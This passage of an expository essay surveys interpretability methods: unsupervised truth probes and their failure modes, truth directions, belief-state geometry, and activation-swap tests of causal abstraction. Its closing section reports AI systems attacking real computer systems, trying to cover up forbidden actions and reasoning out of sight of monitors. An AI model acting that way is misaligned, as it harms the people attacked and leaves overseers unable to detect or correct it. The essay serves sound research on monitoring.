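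Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. We don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer's probabilities for even and odd must add up to 1. Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. A model might track truth differently for each subject, but then researchers couldn't read its beliefs on a new one. Use is the hardest standard to test, because a model trying to deceive and a model trying to inform would both benefit from true beliefs but would write different things.

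### Searching for consistent probabilities

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, based a method on coherence alone. For each yes-no question, they wrote one text that answered "Yes" and one that answered "No", and recorded the model's activations. They subtracted each answer's average activation from the activations for that answer, so that a probe could not simply detect which word came last. They then trained a linear probe to turn the activations into p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and p⁻, the probability that the "No" text is true.

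The training used no correct answers. The probe only had to make this loss as small as possible on average:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gives 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term rewards confidence by requiring one of the probabilities to be near 0. To answer a question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and chooses "Yes" if the result is above 0.5. The loss does not determine which end of the scale means "Yes", so the researchers chose the labelling that gave the higher accuracy.

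Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy on that model stayed above 82%.

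Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth were likely to be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions can be consistent in this way.

### Why arbitrary features pass

Let h be any property that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others. Define a probe by p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0. One of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the second term is also 0. Both terms are squares, so no probe can have a lower loss. The method answers with the average ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h, so the "knowledge" it finds is the arbitrary property h.

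Suppose someone adds the word "Shed" to the end of both texts for some questions and "Banana" for others. The table compares a fairly good truth probe with a probe that reads only the added word. Each pair of numbers gives p⁺ and p⁻.

| Question | Correct answer | Added word | Truth probe | Word probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Shed | 0.9, 0.2 | 1, 0 |
| Are cats reptiles? | No | Shed | 0.2, 0.9 | 1, 0 |
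| Is 22 + 59 = 81? | Yes | Banana | 0.9, 0.2 | 0, 1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | Banana | 0.2, 0.9 | 0, 1 |

The truth probe answers all four questions correctly. Its loss on each is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, because its probabilities add up to 1.1 and the smaller one is 0.2. The word probe answers only half the questions correctly, but its loss is 0. Training would therefore favour the word probe.

A second theorem covers probes that are not perfectly confident. It shows that any probe can be altered to give any chosen set of answers without changing its loss. On each question where the probe disagrees with the chosen answers, the alteration replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. For the first question, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, which is still 0.1 away from 1, so the first term of the loss stays the same. Farquhar and colleagues slightly corrected the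 second term so that a probability near 1 counts as confident, just as one near 0 does. With that correction, the second term stays the same too.

The theorems do not show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by randomly appending "Banana" or "Shed" to film-review prompts for Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The method's accuracy at judging the reviews dropped to chance, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly.

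In a more realistic version, the prompt reported whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the examples in the prompt showed that Alice always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes predicted the answer Alice would give about a new company, though she had not yet given it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the probes may not track Alice's beliefs as such. In the film experiment, for example, they might only detect whether two words in the prompt match.

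Adding more logical rules would make the condition stricter but would not solve the problem. Two unrelated facts, combined with "and", "or" and "not", yield 16 statements with different meanings. There are 65,536 ways to label these true or false. If the only rule is that a statement and its negation get opposite labels, 256 remain. Full logical consistency leaves four, one for each way the two facts could turn out. Consistency alone can't identify which of these four describes the actual world, or which of them the model believes.

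### What recent truth probes find

Several recent studies test whether probes trained with correct answers meet the standards of coherence and uniformity. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10 they ranked negated sentences almost exactly backwards, with false ones above true ones. In the middle layers, the probes worked well on both kinds of sentence.

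Researchers would have concluded that the model has a coherent representation of truth if they had studied a middle layer, but that it has none if they had looked only at layer 5. The right layer also depends on the task. For arithmetic, and for counting how many cities in a list are in a given country, truth became readable in much later layers than for simple facts, and probes transferred less well. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity could accommodate this variation if researchers had a theory that predicted where to look for each kind of statement.

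Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, averaged the difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers across fifty questions. They did this separately for science questions, school biology and questions that invite common misconceptions, which gave one direction for each. In two small models the three directions were almost perpendicular, with cosines between −0.15 and 0.15, where 1 would mean the same direction.

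Estimates from fifty questions are noisy, which lowers the cosine even between two estimates of the same direction. The reported signal-to-noise ratios imply that this cosine should be roughly 0.6 in one model and 0.4 in the other, so noise alone probably does not explain the result. But the direction from the science questions improved the choice of answers in related school subjects, so a low cosine does not mean a probe will fail to transfer. The paper has also appeared under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so its other claim, that the activations hold much more knowledge than the models' answers show, may no longer stand.

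The best recent evidence for a belief-like signal comes from models with false beliefs. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth direction to Qwen3-32B using true and false sentences about cities and translations. It then applied the same direction, unchanged, to versions of the model trained on texts describing different "worlds". Each version's activations moved towards "true" for claims about its own world. A probe that tracked the actual truth would have given the same result for every version.

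The signal might instead reflect familiarity, since each version had read about its own world. Negating the claims helps to test this. In all 12 cases the researchers could test, negation moved claims about a version's own world down along the direction and claims about the other worlds up. Familiarity does not obviously explain why the denial of a claim from an unfamiliar world should look more true than the claim itself. Still, with a threshold that lets through 1% of false statements, the probe detected only half of the true ones in the median model.

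### Beliefs about hidden states

We can rarely work out from ordinary text what probability a perfect reasoner would assign to a statement. Adam Shai and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by training small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on sequences from processes they had designed. Each process has hidden states that determine the chances of the next symbol. An observer who knows the process but sees only the symbols can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each hidden state.

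Suppose a process has two hidden states, A and B, and stays in its current state 90% of the time. It produces the symbol 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B. An observer who starts at even odds and sees a 1 raises the probability of A to 0.8. Allowing for a possible switch lowers it to 0.74. A second 1 would then raise it to 0.92, and a 0 would lower it to 0.42.

With three hidden states, every possible belief is a point in a triangle. For one process, the beliefs that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's activations to the observer's beliefs, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal.

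A network that predicts well must distinguish between sequences that lead to different predictions, so the presence of this information is expected. It is more surprising that its geometry matches the triangle, and that the activations also hold beliefs that make no difference to the next symbol. For example, one process produced two random bits and then a third that was 1 only if the first two differed. The first bit doesn't affect the prediction for the second, but it does affect the belief, because it helps determine the third. The transformer kept this distinction, although in this case the researchers had to combine activations from several layers to recover it.

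In 2025 Mateusz Piotrowski, Shai and colleagues found that a transformer's intermediate layers contain only partial updates, because the network processes all positions in parallel instead of revising one belief step by step. Paul Riechers, Thomas Elliott and Shai found that networks sometimes use a more compact description of the process than its hidden states provide, with quantities that need not be ordinary probabilities. A network that tracks the same process in another way could therefore fail a test that assumes one set of hidden states.

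These experiments provide an exact standard of comparison that research on language models usually lacks. But a linear map with known targets is a probe, so it doesn't show whether the network uses the information the map recovers. And nobody knows the hidden states of the process that produces human writing.

### Economic tests of a classifier

Andrew Caplin, Daniel Martin and Philip Marx took the opposite approach and tested only a network's outputs. They trained a network to predict pneumonia from chest X-rays and varied how heavily the training penalised different errors.

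The penalties matter because an output of 0.56 need not mean that the network's evidence implies a 56% chance of pneumonia. If training gives missed cases w times the usual weight, and the true chance given the evidence is p, the output that minimises the standard penalty is

output = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With w = 3 and p = 0.3, this is 0.9/1.6, or about 0.56. Caplin, Martin and Marx could work backwards from the known penalties to recover the probability of 0.3. Economists infer a person's beliefs from their choices and incentives in much the same way.

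They also tested two theories of how the network learns. One is that training picks the best strategy from a fixed set. The other is that training also counts a strategy's informativeness against it, as if more informative strategies were harder to learn. The table gives the average penalties for two imaginary networks, where lower is better.

| Network | Under penalties A | Under penalties B |
|---|---|---|
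| Trained with penalties A | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Trained with penalties B | 0.28 | 0.40 |

These results contradict the first theory, because the network trained with penalties A could have used the other network's strategy and had a lower penalty, 0.28 instead of 0.30. The second theory can explain them if that strategy was more costly, but it cannot explain every pattern. Exchanging strategies would leave the two networks' total cost unchanged, so the theory requires that an exchange never lower their total penalty. Here an exchange would raise the total, with each network scored under its own penalties, from 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70 to 0.45 + 0.28 = 0.73. The real network's behaviour systematically violated the first theory but fitted the second.

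Like the RPE axioms, these tests rule out whole classes of models without assuming a particular formula for the cost. They cannot show where the network stores a belief, because any system with the same outputs would get the same result.

### What the conditions would still lack

Nobody has proved that a signal meeting all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards must be a belief. Each standard is also a matter of degree, so there is no agreed way to compare a signal that is 95% accurate but often incoherent with one that is coherent but only 80% accurate.

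Herrmann and Levinstein's standards also apply only to a single moment, leaving open how a model's beliefs should change. Probability theory suggests a condition that researchers could test within one prompt. Suppose a probe gives a probability of 0.5 to statement E and 0.4 to "A and E". After the model reads convincing evidence for E, the probability of A should be 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A signal could be coherent both before and after the evidence and still break this rule.

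Another missing condition would connect beliefs to choices. If a model prefers a bet that wins ten points when A is true to one that wins ten points when B is true, a belief signal should be higher for A than for B. Mazeika and colleagues found preferences in language models, which suggests that such a test may be possible, provided the model's choices do not depend on the wording or order of the bets.

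None of these additions would settle whose belief the signal represents. A language model needs to keep track of what various people think in order to predict text. It might have one feature for what a well-informed scientist would believe and another for what the model itself takes to be true. Both could be coherent, work across subjects and change properly with new evidence. Both would be accurate on every question researchers can check, and might differ only where nobody yet knows the answer. To tell them apart, researchers would have to find out which one the model relies on when it is not predicting what the scientist would say.

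## What do experiments that change the network add?

The lottery axioms constrain how a signal responds, but they don't test how it affects the rest of the system. Researchers can test those effects directly in an artificial network, because they can set any activation to any value and run the rest of the network from there. They have much less control in a brain, since a pulse of light cannot reproduce the natural pattern of activity in dopamine neurons.

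### Deleting a part

The simplest experiment is to delete part of the network and see what goes wrong. This can show that the network depends on that part, as when deleting value neurons ruined a model's performance in mathematics, but it can't show what the part encodes.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, demonstrated the problem on a chip from early home computers and games consoles. Engineers understand this chip completely, so conclusions about it can be checked. In a simulation, Jonas and Kording removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and tested whether the chip could still start three video games. Removing 1,565 of them had no effect, and removing 1,560 stopped every game. Some of the others stopped only one game, even though the transistors carry out simple operations, such as steps in binary addition, that aren't specific to any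 game. A researcher might wrongly conclude from these results that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor".

Correlations were no more reliable. The activity of a few transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording examined was directly related to that brightness.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

Instead of deleting a part, researchers can give it the activation it has for a different input and predict exactly how the output should change. The theory behind this method is causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use it as a common language for many ways of studying networks, including sparse autoencoders. A test has four steps:

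1. State an algorithm that might describe the network, including the variables it calculates along the way.
2. Match each variable to a part of the network, such as a direction in one layer.
3. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source. Then run the base again, but replace the chosen part's activation with the one from the source.
4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm and check whether the two outputs agree.

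Suppose a network reads a lottery and a guaranteed amount of money, and outputs which one to take. The lottery pays w dollars with probability p and nothing otherwise. The proposed algorithm calculates the expected reward, e = p × w, and takes the lottery if e is larger than the guaranteed amount.

The base input offers a 0.5 chance of $100 or a guaranteed $30. The lottery's expected reward is $50, so the network takes it. The source input offers a 0.4 chance of $70 or a guaranteed $10. The lottery's expected reward is $28, so the network takes it again. The table shows what the network should do with the base input after a swap, depending on what the swapped part holds.

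| Swapped part holds | Expected reward | Guaranteed amount | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | $28 | $30 | Guaranteed amount |
| Chance of winning | 0.4 × $100 = $40 | $30 | Lottery |
| Size of the prize | 0.5 × $70 = $35 | $30 | Lottery |
| Guaranteed amount | $50 | $10 | Lottery |
| Final choice | – | – | Lottery |

Only the expected reward changes the output. The network now takes the guaranteed amount, which it did not do for either original input. The swapped part therefore cannot simply be passing on the network's answer to the source input.

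A single swap can't show that a part of the network holds the expected reward, because swapping a part that holds both the chance and the size of the prize would give the same result. Researchers can reduce this problem by swapping a single direction, which carries only one number. They also repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Researchers need a baseline to interpret it, because if 70% of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged, a part that does nothing will score 70%.

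Researchers rarely know in advance where a network encodes a variable. A common method, distributed alignment search, starts with a guessed direction and adjusts it until swaps along it produce the algorithm's outputs as often as possible. This makes the method powerful, but the search optimises the same result that researchers then present as evidence.

### Any algorithm can fit if the matching is flexible enough

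Distributed alignment search normally looks for directions, which assumes that the network stores variables linearly, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) allowed any reversible function of a layer's activations. Researchers apply the function, swap some of the resulting numbers, and then reverse the function to get activations the network can use.

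Sutter and colleagues proved that if a network solves a task, such functions can match it perfectly to any algorithm that also solves the task. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are, and that different inputs produce different activations in every layer. In addition, every layer must have some activations that lead to each possible output, and the network must have enough room to give each of the algorithm's variables its own part, in the right order.

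The matching works because the function can act as a lookup table. It can map the activations for each input to whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, it can supply activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. A flexible enough function would make a network appear to calculate expected reward even if the network had memorised the right choice for every lottery and guaranteed amount, and never multiplied a chance by a prize. No data could contradict the claim that some matching exists, just as no data could contradict the theory that people take the first snack that is good enough.

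The proof shows only that these functions exist, but Sutter and colleagues also trained some. Their language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm first determines which of the two names is repeated, then gives the other. With a flexible function, the swaps matched this algorithm perfectly even in models with random weights, which could not do the task.

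Two checks exposed the problem. The matching failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the training sentences. With linear functions, accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, as expected if the functions were finding something the model had learned. But linear functions can also mislead, because their accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's own, which suggests that they had learned part of the task themselves.

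Sutter and colleagues recommend linear functions when there is reason to believe the network stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to trade the function's accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has found a principled way to do this. Researchers who use probes have the same problem.

### Swaps that work for the wrong reason

Even a swap along a single direction can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a three-unit network that copies its input. Units 1 and 3 equal the input, and unit 2 is always 0. The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so unit 1 has no effect. The table shows the result of swapping activations from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

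| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input of 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Swap along unit 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Swap along units 1 and 2 combined | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Unit 3 carries the input to the output, so swapping it gives 5, as expected. But swapping the direction that combines units 1 and 2 also gives 5, even though unit 1 is disconnected from the output and unit 2 is normally dormant. The sum of these two units is 1 for the first input and 5 for the second, and this difference comes from unit 1. The swap adds 4 to the sum, split equally between the units. This raises unit 2 to 2, a value it never has for any real input, which changes the output.

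Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the language model GPT-2 Small, using the same kind of sentences about two people. Earlier work had found that one layer contributed little to this task. They searched this layer for the direction that, when swapped, would best switch the model to the wrong name. Swapping the best direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, but by only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers. Swapping the layer's entire activation slightly strengthened the preference. They also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so what the layer had learned cannot explain the effect.

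By contrast, a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, reversing it. The reduction was still 127.5% without the part of the direction that the most relevant later components do not read. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, which all information passing between layers must go through, and checking any direction with other kinds of experiment.

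Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that unit 3, the correct answer in the copying network, fails the same check. Removing the part of its direction that cannot affect the output makes the swap give 1.8 instead of 5.

That result depends on the direction's length. Removing part of a direction shortens it, which weakens the swap. Restoring the original length, as Makelov and colleagues did in their code, makes the swap give 5 again for both unit 3 and the misleading direction. The copying network is therefore too simple to show whether the check works, because only one direction in it affects the output.

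Wu and colleagues' other criticisms are stronger. The misleading direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of swaps, which Wu and colleagues would count as a failure to find anything. The model's preference for the right name can fall by half without changing its answer, for example if that name's probability drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues respond that several parts of a network often contribute to one answer, so a part can matter without changing the answer by itself.

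Makelov and colleagues also ran an experiment on facts, training a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained this way only has to return the source's answer. The lottery example avoids this problem by using two inputs with the same answer and requiring a different answer after the swap.

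Despite their disagreement, both groups found that information about the order of the names was easy to swap in the residual stream and almost impossible to swap in the disputed layer. A high score on new examples is therefore good evidence that a direction can control the output, but it doesn't show that the network normally uses that direction.

### Axioms for describing a whole network

Swaps usually compare only final outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose axioms that also cover the steps in between. They apply to a mechanistic interpretation, which is a program that people can read and that describes the network's calculation step by step. Researchers must also supply two translations, one that turns activations into the program's symbols and one that turns symbols back into activations. There are four axioms:

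- Prefix equivalence: if the program and the network run on the same input up to a certain step, the network's translated activations match the program's symbols.
- Component equivalence: the same holds for each step by itself, when the program starts that step from the network's own translated activations.
- Prefix replaceability: if the program runs up to a certain step and the network does the rest, the final output stays the same.
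- Component replaceability: the output also stays the same if the program replaces only one step.

Each axiom may fail on a small share of inputs, ε. These errors can add up across steps, so testing each step alone is not enough. If each of ten steps is wrong for 2% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong for as many as 20%.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small network that solves logic puzzles. Each puzzle has ten conditions, such as "A is true or B is false", and the network must decide whether any combination of true and false satisfies them all. Their program first reads the conditions and then tries combinations. They wrote two versions of the second part, one with simple rules for what activates each unit and one with more complex ones.

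| Test | Simple rules | Complex rules |
|---|---|---|
| Program's symbols differ from the network's | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Replacing the network's steps changes the output | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The simple rules describe the network's internal state less accurately but preserve its output better, so a researcher who compared only outputs would have preferred the less accurate description.

The results also depend on how activations are translated into symbols and back. To turn symbols back into activations, Palumbo and colleagues set each active unit to 2, although they counted any unit above 0.5 as active. Without this amplification, replacing the steps changed 13.5% of outputs with the simple rules and 24.9% with the complex ones. In a network that does modular addition, the standard for calling two states equal mattered even more. One step always matched the program when states with the same later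 effects counted as equal, but never when the researchers instead rounded the numbers to one decimal place.

A signal that violates Caplin and Dean's conditions cannot fit any RPE model. But Palumbo and colleagues' axioms test one program together with one pair of translations, so the joint-test problem applies again: if the axioms fail, a different program or translation might still succeed.

Passing these axioms also shows less than passing the conditions that Caplin and Dean proved sufficient with two prizes. Palumbo and colleagues call their axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and the lookup trick can satisfy all four. Under Sutter and colleagues' assumptions, one translation could identify the input and return the symbols the program should have, and the other could pick any activations that lead to the right output. Palumbo and colleagues used much simpler translations, which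 their axioms don't require, and suggested two stricter axioms for future work. Under these, one could convert the program back into a network with the same structure or even the same weights.

### Which false claims survive both kinds of test?

The lottery axioms require no theory of how the network computes, but they assume that rewards and beliefs stay the same throughout the experiment. Swaps require the experimenter to specify an algorithm and a place to look for each variable. They also assume that the network behaves normally when it receives a mixture of activations from two inputs.

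Because of these differences, each method can catch errors that the other misses. Suppose a network reads about the $5 lotteries and reports whether the result was better or worse than expected. Suppose also that researchers claim one of its features is an RPE that the network uses for its report. The table shows four ways they could be wrong.

| What the feature really is | Lottery axioms | Swaps |
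|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | Fails A3 | Passes between uncertain lotteries |
| An RPE that later layers ignore | Passes | Fails |
| A disconnected RPE combined with a dormant unit | Passes | Passes |
| A word's tone combined with its improbability | Passes | Passes on prompts with the same wording |

A win from an uncertain lottery is always better than expected and a loss is always worse, so the network's report would be right even if the swap changed only the reward. Having the network report the size of the surprise would reveal whether this had happened.

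The disconnected RPE is the misleading direction from the copying network. If that network's input is an RPE, the combination of units 1 and 2 rises and falls with the input and so satisfies all three axioms. A swap along this direction also changes the output correctly, although the network normally uses only unit 3.

The last feature passes both tests if every prompt reports the result as "won" or "lost" and the network relies on this shortcut. Prompts that report the result as a drawn number instead would expose the shortcut. Swaps can show that a network uses a feature, the hardest of the four standards for belief to test, but they cannot show that the feature means the same thing in situations the researchers did not try.

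Jonas and Kording propose trying such methods first on systems that people already understand. For neural networks, researchers can use a compiler that turns a program into a transformer, so they know the algorithm in advance. They could compile one network that calculates expected reward and another that uses only the chance of winning. A good test should accept the expected-reward description for the first and reject it for the second. Jonas and Kording warn against assuming that a chip works like a brain, and a compiled network may likewise be much tidier than a trained one. But a method that fails on compiled networks is unlikely to work on trained ones.

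### How much laboratories rely on these methods

AI companies are using what they can read from a network before they have a complete theory of how it works. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from mainly trying to fully explain how networks work toward research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a similar change there.

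One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read its written reasoning may miss problems. Another is that investigators want to know what led AI systems to attack real computer systems and try to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a main defence.

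Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the Jacobian lens, a tool that uses the effects of small changes in a layer's activations to identify which concepts the layer represents. Their version improves on the original mostly by discarding groups of activations that give poor readings. In their tests, it identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, though they present the work as preliminary. Both versions use a single linear function for each layer, which limits how much the tool can calculate by itself.

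The evidence required for a reading of a signal depends on how the reading will be used. A monitor can work with a signal that the model never uses, as long as the signal still accompanies the bad behaviour in new situations. An investigator who says that a model acted because it expected a reward makes a causal claim, and a misleading swap could make the wrong explanation look right.
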